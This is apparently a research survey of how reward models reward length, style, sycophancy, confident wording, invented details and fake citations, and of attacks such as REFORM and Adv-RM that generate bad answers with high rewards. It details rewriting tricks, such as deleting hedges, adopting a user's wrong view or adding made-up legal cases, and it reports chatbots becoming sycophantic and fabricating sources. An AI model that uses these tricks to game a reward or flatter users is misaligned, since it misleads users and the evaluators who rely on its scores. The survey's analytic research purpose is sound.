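A reward model may also respond to traits of a text that nobody has named. Fein and colleagues asked whether rewards depend on how typical a text is of one language model's writing. A language model assigns a probability to any text, so it can measure how expected an answer is even if another model wrote it. For language model $m$, prompt $x$ and answer $y$, the score is the log-probability per byte:

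$$s_m(y\mid x)=\frac{\log P_m(y\mid x)}{\text{bytes}(y)}.$$

Plain, predictable prose scores high under every model, so this number alone doesn't isolate a style. The researchers therefore subtracted the median score from a panel of other models:

$$\Delta s_m(x,y)=s_m(y\mid x)-\operatorname*{median}_{p\neq m}\, s_p(y\mid x).$$

Suppose an answer scores −0.50 under a Llama model and the median for the other models is −0.60. The difference is +0.10, so the text is more typical of that Llama model than of the other models. A negative difference would mean it is less typical.

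The study used ten language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, and 4,800 answers to real users' prompts written by 24 different models. For each of the five reward models from the length tests, it computed the rank correlation between the reward and $\Delta s_m$. Ignoring sign, the correlations averaged 0.08 to 0.12 across the ten language models. For individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in reward ranks they explain, which is about 1% on average and 4–16% for the individual cases. DeBERTa, the oldest reward model, was about as sensitive as the newer ones.

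The correlations survived several changes of method, including other ways of averaging and smaller panels. But they do not establish that the reward is contaminated, as Fein and colleagues claim, because a strong model's typical text may be better. If answers that resemble a recent Qwen model's are more accurate than answers that resemble a 2023 Llama model's, a sound reward model would produce both positive and negative correlations. The calculation also pools answers to different prompts, which made the preference for length look larger than it was. Correlations within each prompt, among answers matched for quality, would be much stronger evidence.

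If part of the effect comes from style, it affects every experiment that uses a rewriter. None of these papers tests this directly, but we can infer that a rewriter leaves some of its own habits in the text and that these may raise or lower the reward. The choice of rewriter would therefore be a confounder. Two testers could add the same attribute to the same answers and get different results because one used Llama and the other GPT-4o.

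The rewriter's own style matters more when it replaces more of the text. Wang and colleagues asked for minimal edits, and their three rewriters produced broadly similar changes in reward, so style probably had a limited influence there. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, both responses in each pair have GPT-4o's habits. In reWordBench, the same Llama model fully paraphrased both the better and the worse answer in each pair. If the original answers came from models with different styles, and a reward model had been using style to tell them apart, paraphrasing would remove that clue. Some of the lost accuracy could then come from losing the clue rather than from sensitivity to wording itself.

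It would be easy to test directly whether the choice of rewriter changes the score. A tester could have several language models paraphrase the same answers under the same neutral instruction, check that quality stayed the same, and compare the average rewards. Any consistent difference would be due to the rewriter. An attacker could run the same comparison and then use the highest-scoring model for all later rewrites.

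## Do flattery and agreement with the user raise the score?

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several kinds of edit, and evidence about one may not hold for another. Suppose a teacher writes, "I'm sure you can see the Great Wall of China from the Moon. What else should I tell my class about it?" The table shows invented replies.

| Edit | Reply |
|---|---|
| None (original) | You can't see the wall from the Moon. It runs for thousands of kilometres, and several dynasties built it. |
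| Praising the user | Your class is lucky to have you! You can't see the wall from the Moon. It runs for thousands of kilometres, and several dynasties built it. |
| Adopting the user's opinion | Yes, you can see the wall from the Moon. It runs for thousands of kilometres, and several dynasties built it. |
| Dropping the correction | It runs for thousands of kilometres, and several dynasties built it. |

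Adding praise doesn't change the facts in the reply, but adopting the user's opinion here adds a false claim. Dropping the correction leaves only true sentences, but the teacher will still tell the class something false. A rewriter can praise any user, but it can adopt an opinion only if the user has stated one, and drop a correction only if the user has made a mistake.

In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues also describe a more superficial kind of sycophancy, in which a model inserts stock phrases such as "you're right that" regardless of the rest of the answer.

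### A persuasive falsehood against a correction

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the reward model that Anthropic used to train its chatbot Claude 2. The replies they tested both agreed with a user's mistaken opinion and left out the correction. They collected 266 misconceptions, about half from the TruthfulQA test set and a podcast about health fads, and the rest from GPT-4. In each prompt, a user stated a misconception and asked for a comment.

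The reward model scored three replies to each prompt: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a convincing reply that agreed with the user's misconception. It scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. The explained correction usually beat the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions (those that Claude 2 rated most likely to be true) the agreeing reply won 45% of the time.

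The 95% figure exaggerates how much agreement raises the score. A bare correction gives no reasons, so the comparison was between a developed argument and a short denial. The researchers had also chosen each agreeing reply as the best of 4,096 attempts, using the reward model behind an earlier Anthropic model. They didn't select the corrections this way. If the attempts were independent and the two reward models scored alike, the selection alone would add about 3.6 standard deviations to the reward. The experiment still gives a fair picture of what a persistent attacker could achieve.

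Sharma and colleagues also asked crowd workers to choose between the agreeing reply and the explained correction without using the internet. The workers usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The replies were to somebody else, so workers who chose the agreeing one weren't doing so because it agreed with something they had written. They may have shared the misconception or been persuaded by the argument. On hard misconceptions, a tester needs to check the facts, because a panel of non-experts can make the same mistake as the reward model.

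In a further test, the reward model chose among 4,096 replies from a language model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, the reply it chose failed to refute the user about 75% of the time. A perfect selector, which always chose a truthful reply if there was one, failed about 25% of the time. So a truthful reply was available for about three quarters of these misconceptions, and the reward model failed to choose one in roughly two thirds of those cases.

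Even so, selecting by reward reduced sycophancy across the misconceptions as a whole. The reduction was larger when a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's acknowledgement, came before the conversation. The reward model's weights were the same in both conditions, so how much it rewards agreement depends partly on what the user seems to want.

### When the user suggests an answer

Fein and colleagues tested only whether reward models favor answers that adopt the user's stated opinion, using questions with verifiable answers. They took the five reward models from their length tests and four question sets covering mathematics, common sense and general knowledge. For each model, they kept only the questions on which it scored the correct answer highest. They then added a suggested answer to the user's message and measured how often the model preferred that answer.

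The filter matters because favoring the user's suggestion might be reasonable when a reward model can't identify the correct answer. Here, each model had already ranked the correct answer first, so it should agree with 0% of wrong suggestions and 100% of right ones.

| Reward model | Agrees with a wrong suggestion | Agrees with a right suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7% | 95.9% |
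| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8% | 89.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1% | 84.0% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3% | 99.6% |
| DeBERTa | 63.3% | 60.2% |

AllenAI-Llama-8B and DeBERTa have similar rates in the first column, but probably for different reasons. AllenAI-Llama-8B almost never switches away from the correct answer when the user suggests that answer, so its 58.3% seems to reflect deference to the user rather than sensitivity to any added sentence. DeBERTa switches away from the correct answer on about 40% of questions even when the user suggests it, so its rankings may change whenever the prompt changes. A control in which the user adds a neutral sentence would show how much of the first column comes from this instability.

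The filter makes the comparison between models uneven because each model is tested on a different set of questions. A weak reward model also ranks some correct answers first by luck, and small changes to the prompt can easily overturn those rankings.

A reward model's size and training both seem to affect how often it agrees with a user's wrong suggestions. The two Skywork-Qwen models share a training recipe, and the larger one agrees much less often. Skywork-Llama-8B and AllenAI-Llama-8B both build on Llama 3.1 8B but were trained differently, and AllenAI-Llama-8B agrees nearly twice as often.

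This test changes the user's message, which a rewriter can't do. But when the user has already named a wrong answer, replacing the correct answer with the user's raises the reward on 24% to 63% of these questions. That satisfies both conditions for an attack, because the reward rises and the new answer is verifiably worse. The rewriter has nothing to adopt if the user hasn't stated a view, and adopting a correct view improves the answer or changes nothing. An attacker can therefore exploit this weakness only on prompts that state a mistaken view, but doing so takes no skill.

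### Does preference data reward agreement?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 pairs of answers from hh-rlhf, Anthropic's public collection of human preferences. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and a statistical model predicted the human choice from those comparisons. The statistical model was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

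Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, but no single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about six percentage points, or about 0.24 points of reward under the Bradley–Terry formula. People also favoured truthful answers, other things being equal.

Some of the preference for agreement may be justified. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined hh-rlhf and two other preference datasets with a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Reward models trained on such data could learn to reward agreement without learning when it is appropriate. That would fit the results for AllenAI-Llama-8B, which agrees with nearly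 all correct suggestions and more than half of the wrong ones.

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) argues that preference training plays only a secondary role in making chatbots sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues also found sycophancy in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, which suggests that earlier stages of training contribute. A reward model can still give agreement too high a score, even if a chatbot became sycophantic outside preference training.

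Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training against a reward model makes a policy agree more. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's belief and 0 if it doesn't, and let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. For the ideal trained policy, proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$, the share begins to change at the rate

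$$\left.\frac{d\,P(A=1)}{d(1/\beta)}\right|_{1/\beta=0}=\mathrm{Cov}(A,R)=p(1-p)\big(\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=1]-\mathbb{E}[R\mid A=0]\big).$$

A small $1/\beta$ corresponds to light training. Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree with the user, and they score 0.5 points higher on average than the others. With $1/\beta=0.5$, the share of answers that agree rises by about $0.2\times0.8\times0.5\times0.5=0.04$, to 24%.

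Whether light training makes the policy agree with users more or less often depends only on the average difference in reward between answers that agree and answers that don't. Even if agreeing answers score higher because they are longer or more confident, light training would still make the policy agree more often. Shapira and colleagues report that such reward gaps were common in their experiments and that the policy's behaviour drifted in every configuration they considered.

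### How an agreeing phrase becomes a cue

Several research groups have added an agreeing phrase to training data to test whether a reward model learns to reward it. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) added "Yes, you are right." to the start of one answer in 80% of the training pairs from HelpSteer3, a preference dataset. They varied how often the preferred answer received the phrase and trained an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model on each version of the data.

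They then tested each reward model on clean pairs and on pairs in which the rejected answer began with the phrase.

| How often the preferred answer had the phrase in training | Accuracy on clean pairs | Accuracy with the phrase on rejected answers |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 86.4% | 79.7% |
| 50% | 86.3% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 82.3% | 90.7% |

In the first row, a four-word phrase with no information about the question lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.7 percentage points. In the last row, the effect reverses because that reward model was trained on data where the phrase appeared mostly in rejected answers. It gave answers containing the phrase lower scores, which made bad answers easier to identify. When the phrase was equally common in chosen and rejected answers, moving it made little difference. A reward model learns from the labels whether the phrase should raise or lower the score.

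The phrase's position depended only on the label, not on the content of the answer. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model should therefore add $\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$ points to any answer with the phrase, however good or bad the rest is. A worse answer with the phrase will then outscore a better one without it if it would otherwise trail by less than 0.85 points.

Pairs without the phrase contain no information about its value, so the ideal bonus is the same even if only 20% of pairs contain it. In practice, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points at 20%, compared with 6.7 points when more pairs contained the phrase. The reward model apparently learned the cue less completely from fewer examples.

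The researchers introduced this bias themselves, so the experiment shows how a reward model can acquire one, not that HelpSteer3 or any released reward model has it. They also inserted the phrase whether or not the user had claimed anything, so the experiment tests a stock phrase rather than the adoption of the user's opinion.

Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, planted the same phrase in data where the user always offers an answer, right or wrong. In training, the phrase usually accompanied correct answers. When they weakened that link in the test data, the ordinary reward model's accuracy fell as low as 47%, no better than the 49% from assigning rewards at random. The model was small and built on BERT, an older language model. The paper's other results imply that even a version trained on clean data would have reached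 no more than about 68% in that condition, so the model had learned little about the answers that could outweigh the phrase.

Yang and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 80% of preferred answers and 20% of rejected ones in the training data. They call the phrase sycophantic, although it neither praises nor agrees with anyone. On dialogue test data where some answers began with the phrase, a standard reward model trained on the altered data was 11.4 points less accurate than one trained on clean data. On other benchmarks, the average loss was 5.8 points. Almost any opening could become a cue in the same way, so these results are evidence about phrases in general more than about sycophancy.

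A policy can also keep using a planted cue. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. After reinforcement learning, they sampled 50 answers to each test prompt. For 92.67% of prompts, all 50 contained the phrase. The starting model already tended to use it because it had been fine-tuned on the preferred answers, so the reward model wasn't the only cause. But with a reward model designed to ignore the cue, the figure was 19.78%, which suggests that the ordinary reward model did much to sustain the phrase's use.

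### Praise on its own

The evidence that praise raises the reward is much weaker than the evidence that agreement does. None of these studies adds a compliment to an otherwise unchanged answer and compares the two rewards.

The closest test is by Sharma and colleagues, who asked chatbots to comment on the same argument with and without a line such as "I wrote the argument", and had GPT-4 judge which review was more positive. Chatbots gave more positive reviews when users said they liked or had written the work. This tendency grew during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, which suggests that its reward model may have favoured positive reviews, although reinforcement learning changes many habits at once. Also, a review that overrates an argument differs in content from an honest one, whereas adding a compliment to the start of a correct answer leaves the rest of the answer unchanged.

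Other results give little reason to expect a large effect from praise. The reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* didn't choose sycophantic answers more often than people did. *reward-lens* returned negative effects for sycophancy, so some reward models may even penalise it, but those effects come from only two pairs of answers.

A test of praise would need to control for the effect of a familiar opening, because the planted-phrase experiments show that a reward model can learn to give higher scores to responses that begin with any familiar sentence. A tester could compare "What a great question!" with a neutral opening of the same length, and repeat the comparison with several wordings.

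## Do confident wording and invented facts raise the score?

Deleting a few words can make an answer sound more certain. If a chatbot writes "I'm not sure, but I think the capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott", a rewriter can cut this to "The capital of Mauritania is Nouakchott". The reader then no longer has a reason to check the answer. That does no harm here, because Nouakchott is correct, but the same edit would make a wrong answer worse.

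Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, measured how confident wording affects readers. They showed 25 people hard questions about capital cities with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time after an opening such as "I'm certain it's", and chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time after a hedge. They relied on replies with a plain opening such as "The answer is" about as often as on those that began with "I'm certain".

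Removing a hedge can stop a reader from checking an answer, while adding "I'm certain" to a plain answer changed little for these readers. A reward model might also respond to one edit and not the other, so a tester has to measure the effect of each separately.

### What researchers found in 2024

Zhou and colleagues also looked for the source of chatbots' overconfidence. They compared base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and preference datasets, and concluded that training on human feedback was a key contributor. The people who labelled the preference data were biased against answers that expressed uncertainty, so a reward model trained on those labels would learn to score hedged answers lower.

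In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models favor answers that state high confidence. They made two copies of answers from RewardBench and ended each copy with a line such as "Confidence: 9". One copy had a random score from 7 to 10 and the other had a score from 0 to 3, and the prompt explained the 0-to-10 scale. ArmoRM consistently gave the high-confidence copy the higher reward, as did Tulu-2-DPO-7B, a chatbot trained directly on preference pairs, whose own probabilities can serve as a reward.

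Both reward models gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, whether RewardBench labels those answers good or bad. A good answer deserves high confidence, so only the result for bad answers is a fault, and an attacker could exploit it. When Leng and colleagues added a high confidence score to the bad answer in each pair and a low one to the good answer, the bad answer got the higher reward substantially more often than it did without the confidence scores.

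However, these comparisons always compare a high confidence score with a low one. The results would look the same whether "Confidence: 9" raised the reward or "Confidence: 2" lowered it. Most answers don't come with a confidence score, so an attacker would need to know whether adding a high one raises the reward.

### One hedge, five reward models

Fein and colleagues tested hedging in words on the five reward models from their length experiments, using the same four question sets as their sycophancy test. The direct version of each answer was "The answer is …" and the hedged version was "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is …". Writing $C$ for a correct answer, $I$ for an incorrect one and $U$ for the hedge, they expect an unbiased reward model that is capable at the task to rank the versions as follows:

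$$R(C)\;\ge\; R(C+U)\;\ge\; R(I+U)\;\ge\; R(I).$$

A correct answer should always score higher than an incorrect one. Hedging should lower a correct answer's score, because it makes the reader doubt a true statement, and raise an incorrect answer's score, because it warns the reader.

The first two columns of figures below are averages over the four question sets.

| Reward model | Direct wrong answer beats hedged wrong answer | Hedged correct answer beats direct wrong answer | Accuracy lost by hedging the correct answer (points) |
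|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 66% | 40% | 9.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 74% | 52% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 87% | 53% | 23.1 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 95% | 46% | 27.1 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 95% | 28% | 30.6 |

All five reward models usually scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged one, which reverses the last step of the ranking. On the mathematics questions, the four newer models did so at least 94% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and question set was AllenAI-Llama-8B on PlausibleQA, a general-knowledge set, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

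Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. DeBERTa's accuracy fell the least, but it was also the lowest on average before the hedge, so it had less room to fall.

The first column can also be read as the success rate of an attack that deletes this hedge from the start of a wrong answer. The deletion raises the reward between 66% and 95% of the time, depending on the model, and the reader loses the warning. The attacker doesn't need to know the subject or even whether the answer is wrong.

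The experiment tested only one hedge, on one-sentence answers. It had no control with a neutral opening of similar length, such as "Having read the question, I can say that the answer is …". The planted-phrase experiments showed that reward models can learn to raise or lower scores for an opening that is irrelevant to the answer, so some of the penalty may be unrelated to uncertainty.

Fein and colleagues also ran a version of the confidence-score test with the labels "low", "medium" and "high". They correlated the label that earned the highest reward with whether the reward model had picked the correct answer. A well-calibrated reward model would show a strong positive correlation. The highest was 0.35, for Skywork-Llama-8B, and DeBERTa's was almost exactly zero. A correlation near zero could mean that a model nearly always gives the highest reward to "high", or that its choice of label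 is close to random, so the correlation doesn't measure how much a confident label adds to the reward.

These experiments support the claim that removing a hedge raises the reward, but none of them tested whether adding emphasis to a plain answer, such as "definitely" or "without question", also raises it.

### Invented details about invented events

A rewriter can also make an answer sound well informed by adding invented facts. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions about plausible events that never happened. Using a handwritten attribute, they instructed the rewriters to add specific, subtly false details about the event. The details raised Skywork-Llama-8B's reward by 2.52 ± 0.51 on average, but the LLM judge preferred the versions with invented details only 15.6% of the time.

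The 2.52-point increase is about six times the 0.41 points that triple spaces earned. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it raises a response's chance of being preferred over an equally scored one from 50% to 93%. A policy is also much more likely to learn this edit than triple spacing, because language models already invent details without being asked. Wang and colleagues speculate that such rewards may be one reason chatbots become more convincing during RLHF.

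The events never took place, so we know the added details are false without relying on the judge. But the rewrites may have changed more than the level of detail. Some original answers may have told the user that there was no record of the event. Adding details would turn that correction into agreement with the user's mistaken premise, and reward models often favour agreement. To separate the two effects, a tester could start only with answers that already accept the premise and compare a vague version of each with a specific one.

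Two narrower attributes from the search also raised the reward on these questions. One was a short, unsourced quotation from a named official or agency, such as "That's false." The other was a claim to have just run a search, followed by its supposed findings. Both passed the validation round, which is weaker evidence than passing the final test.

These edits can add invented evidence to an answer whose conclusion is true. For example, an answer may correctly say that an event never happened, but support this with a made-up quote from an official saying "That's false." A checker that looked only at the conclusion would pass the answer. The claimed search is even harder to check from the text, since only a record of the chatbot's actions could show that no search took place.

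### Legal answers with one planted flaw

RewardHackBench, the test set from *HARVE*, covers a wider range of false and misleading content. It has 1,203 pairs, each with a good answer and a "hacked" one. For 784 of them, two lawyers drafted or revised questions and good answers about law, policy and compliance. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer to add one flaw while keeping its length, structure and register, and law students reviewed the results. The hacked answers averaged 1.01 times as many words as the good ones.

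These pairs fall into three categories:

- **Surface mimicry** adds invented cases, empty legal jargon or real citations that don't support the point.
- **Broken reasoning** leaves out part of a legal test or reverses the burden of proof.
- **Sycophancy** bends the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants, replaces the answer with disclaimers, or removes appropriate caveats.

The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test set, and cover off-topic answers and polished answers with mistakes. Most of the hacked answers in these pairs were written separately, not edited from the good ones. An error on these pairs shows that a reward model ranked a worse answer too high, but not that an edit raised its score. In the legal pairs, the hacked answer is an edited version of the good one, so each error is either a successful rewriting attack or a tie.

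The table gives the percentage of held-out pairs in which the hacked answer scored at least as high as the good one. (Skywork 8B is the older model from the paraphrase tests.)

| Reward model | Surface mimicry | Broken reasoning | Sycophancy | Off-topic | Style over substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43 | 26 | 17 | 48 | 24 |
| InternLM 1.8B | 10 | 34 | 37 | 48 | 21 |
| GRM-Llama 3B | 45 | 16 | 35 | 11 | 20 |
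| Skywork-V2-Llama 3B | 22 | 11 | 18 | 19 | 16 |
| RM-Mistral 7B | 16 | 21 | 21 | 53 | 28 |
| FsfairX 8B | 19 | 21 | 26 | 46 | 24 |
| Skywork 8B | 28 | 16 | 14 | 8 | 16 |
| InternLM 20B | 16 | 19 | 17 | 33 | 12 |

No model does well in every category, and their weaknesses differ. The error rate on invented sources ranges from 1.6% for InternLM 20B to 66% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. An attacker who adds a fake case to every answer would do well against Skywork-Qwen-0.6B but lose points against InternLM 20B.

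It is hard to add exactly one flaw to an answer without changing its length. In the example printed in *HARVE*, a tenant asks about defences, procedural steps and what a court will consider. The hacked answer cites a made-up case, *Garcia v. Evergreen Props.*, but also drops the advice to file a response with the court on time and attend the hearings. A reward model could correctly score the good answer higher because it covers the procedure, without detecting the fake case. If many pairs are like this one, the error rates understate how well an invented citation works when the rest of the answer stays intact.

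RewardHackBench also complicates the results on hedging. In one group of legal pairs, GPT-5-mini removed words like "likely", "generally" and "in most cases" and stated the conclusions as certain. This raised the reward or left it unchanged in 79% of pairs for GRM-Llama 3B and 60% for FsfairX, but only 29% for Skywork-Qwen-0.6B. Yet in Fein and colleagues' test, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B scored the direct wrong answer above the hedged one 95% of the time.

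The contrast may arise because the two kinds of hedge differ in meaning. "I'm not entirely sure" expresses the writer's doubt, while "in most cases" is part of the legal rule, so an answer without it is less accurate. A reward model could penalise admitted doubt and still give credit for a legal qualification. The answers also differ in length and subject, though, so a fair test would put both kinds of hedge into the same answers.

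### Fake citations and the rewards that might encourage them

If reward models gave higher scores to answers with citations without checking the citations, training could teach a chatbot to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) looked for signs of this in a pre-registered study, with the hypotheses and analysis plan recorded before any model answered a question.

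The study tested twelve open models on 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. The models came from three families, each with a base model and versions from three later stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct source. Each model answered every question under several prompts.

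Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of answers containing a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% among models with further training. Among base models, the share fell from 9% to under 1%, largely because they stopped citing anything. Asking for a longer answer raised fabrication much less than asking for citations did, with a difference of 28 points after a correction to the citation checks and 13 points without it.

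The main registered prediction failed. Naboulsi expected training to increase fabrication most on questions with real but obscure sources. Fabrication on those questions rose from about 5% to 57%, but it rose about as steeply where the sources were well known. The study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that to 83%, and the effect still didn't appear. One of the added models also weakened the finding about base models, because it fabricated more when asked for citations, as the trained models did.

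Most of the rise in fabrication happened during supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers without a reward model. This stage multiplied the odds of fabrication by about ten, and later stages brought the total to about 17 times the original odds. This suggests that rewards are not the main cause. As Naboulsi acknowledges, the results also fit the simpler explanation that trained models follow instructions, so they supply sources when asked, even when they don't know any.

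Naboulsi also tested whether a simple scoring rule would favour the models that fabricate. The rule was a small preference model trained on four features of an answer's citations: how many there were, whether their format was correct, how plausible the authors looked, and how plausible the venues looked. It couldn't check whether a cited work existed. On answers from a model family not used in its training, it preferred the trained model's answer to the base model's 85.8% of the time.

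Nearly all of that preference came from the number of citations. The base model averaged 0.09 citations per answer and the trained model 1.31. When Naboulsi kept only pairs in which both answers had the same number of citations, the preference rate fell to 51.6%. Of those 904 pairs, 856 were ties, and the trained model won 38 of the other 48. So how convincing the citations looked had very little effect.

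The experiment shows that a scorer that counts citations without checking them would favour a model that fabricates more. It can't show that real reward models work this way, because the preference model had only four features and seems to have learned to recognise text from trained models rather than predict people's choices. In RewardHackBench, which tests real reward models, an invented source usually raises the score from some models and lowers it from others. Neither experiment shows that a reward caused a chatbot to fabricate. Testing that would require training the same model with different rewards and comparing the results.

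### Ignorance or a reward for detail?

A reward model receives only the prompt and the answer, so it cannot check a date or a case name unless its weights encode that fact. It may still learn to reward specific claims, because in ordinary training data they are often true and labellers like them.

In an invented example, 90% of the specific details in the training answers are true. A true detail makes an answer 1 point better and a false one makes it 3 points worse. If the reward model can't tell them apart, its best estimate of what a detail is worth is

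$$0.9\times 1-0.1\times 3=+0.6.$$

That is a sensible estimate for ordinary answers. But a rewriter who adds only false details gains 0.6 points for each one, even though each makes the answer 3 points worse. If labellers catch only half of the false details and credit the rest as true, the estimate rises to 0.8.

Failing to distinguish true details from false ones wouldn't by itself produce this gain. If a reward model had that flaw but didn't reward detail, an answer would score about the same with or without the added details. To separate the flaw from a reward for detail, a tester needs three versions of each answer: one without the detail, one with a true detail, and one with a false detail that is just as long and precise.

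| Effect on the reward, compared with no detail | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Neither detail changes it | The reward model can't tell them apart and doesn't reward detail |
| Both raise it equally | It can't tell them apart and rewards detail |
| Both raise it, the true one more | It can partly tell them apart, but the reward for detail outweighs the penalty for falsehood |
| The true one raises it and the false one lowers it | It can tell them apart well enough to resist the attack |

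The tester should also check whether the reward model can distinguish the true statement from the false one, for example by having it score each on its own. If the true statement scores higher but adding the false one to an answer still raises the answer's score, lack of knowledge can't explain the increase.

None of the studies above includes this test. Wang and colleagues' questions are about fictitious events, so answers could not add true details, and the reward model may not have been able to distinguish these events from real ones.

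RewardHackBench allows a partial comparison, because some of its hacked answers contain invented cases and others contain real citations that don't support the point. Three of the four smallest reward models have roughly similar error rates on both. Skywork-Qwen-0.6B errs on 66% of answers with invented cases and 54% of those with irrelevant real citations, while the rates are 56% and 46% for GRM-Llama 3B and 6% and 4% for InternLM 1.8B. The fourth, Skywork-V2-Llama 3B, has a lower error rate on invented cases (15%) than on irrelevant real ones (34%). InternLM 1.8B's low error rates may only reflect a tendency to give lower scores to answers with extra citations, rather than an ability to spot fake cases. Adding a real and relevant citation would test this, because a model that spots fakes shouldn't mark that answer down.

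The evidence on hedging is better, because Fein and colleagues split their results by whether each reward model had ranked the correct answer first. If the penalty for hedging depended on whether the model could identify the correct answer, it should weaken on questions that the model got wrong, but on mathematics it hardly did. The four newer models scored the direct version of the correct answer above the hedged version at least 99.9% of the time when they had ranked the answers correctly, and at least 99.4% of the time when they hadn't. On PlausibleQA, AllenAI-Llama-8B's rate fell from 85% when it had ranked the answers correctly to 24% when it hadn't. So the same reward model can penalise hedging almost automatically on one kind of question, while on another the penalty depends on the content.

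## How do rewriting attacks compare with other ways of attacking a reward model?

A rewriting attack edits a finished answer. Other attacks write a whole new text, guided by the reward model's scores, so they can produce text that no editing instruction would lead to. They usually need many more scores, and the results can be hard to read or describe.

### Choosing each token by its reward

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, used a reward model to choose an answer's tokens one at a time. Their method, REFORM, looks for good answers with low rewards and for bad answers with high rewards. An attacker wants the bad answers with high rewards. To find them, the researchers trained a language model on preference data with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write answers people reject. At each step, REFORM takes this model's five most probable next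 tokens, adds each in turn to the unfinished answer, and has the reward model score the five results. It keeps the token $v$ with the highest value of

$$R(x,y_{<i}v)+\alpha\log\pi^{-}(v\mid x,y_{<i}),$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\pi^{-}$ is the model trained on reversed labels. The first term favours a high reward. The second favours a probable token, which keeps the text readable, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. An answer of 200 tokens takes 1,000 scores.

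REFORM found more bad answers with high rewards when it could choose among ten or more tokens, but the text became less readable. Even with five, one answer about stealing personal data contained several spelling mistakes. It scored 6.0, while the dataset's own two answers, which were also harmful, scored 3.4 and 2.8.

One study compared REFORM with a language model that rewrote answers, either at random or by changing named attributes. REFORM found good answers with low rewards, which rewriting failed to do. Rewriting did find bad answers with high rewards, and REFORM had no clear advantage at this. The reward models were also easy targets. They were trained on two safety datasets and ranked only 63% and 69% of ordinary test pairs correctly.

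In a workshop version of their paper, Pathmanathan and Huang added a larger reward model built on Qwen. REFORM found answers that exploited a multilingual weakness in this model that the earlier Mistral model didn't have. A tester with a fixed list of attributes might never have checked for that weakness.

### Training a policy to attack

Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy to write bad answers that earn high rewards. Their method, Adv-RM, needs scores from the target, $R_1$, and from a second reward model, $R_2$. After standardising both, it gives the attacking policy the reward

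$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average reward that the target gives the starting model's answers to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that an answer below the threshold always earns less than one above it.

Suppose $\lambda$ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model gets a reward of 21. An answer that scores 3 and 2 gets −17, although it scores higher on the target. The policy therefore learns to write text that scores very low on the second model and still scores above average on the target. Removing the threshold cut the success rate from 93% to zero in one experiment, and giving the two models equal weight cut it to 16%.

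Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three large reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. They compared Adv-RM with two other attacks. One was TextFooler, which replaces words with synonyms. The other was a policy trained on the target model's reward in the ordinary way, but for three times as long as the training that gave the best results. The table shows how often the target model scored the attack's answer higher than an answer that people preferred.

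| Target | TextFooler | Prolonged ordinary training | Adv-RM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Gemma 27B | 20% | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 13% | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron 340B | 18% | 18% | 79% |

Each figure comes from about 50 samples, so the true rate behind the 100% could be about 94%. Adv-RM had similar success rates with DeepSeek R1 as the LLM judge, but Llama 405B confirmed only 24% of its attacks on Llama-Nemotron 70B, perhaps because the same answers fooled that judge too.

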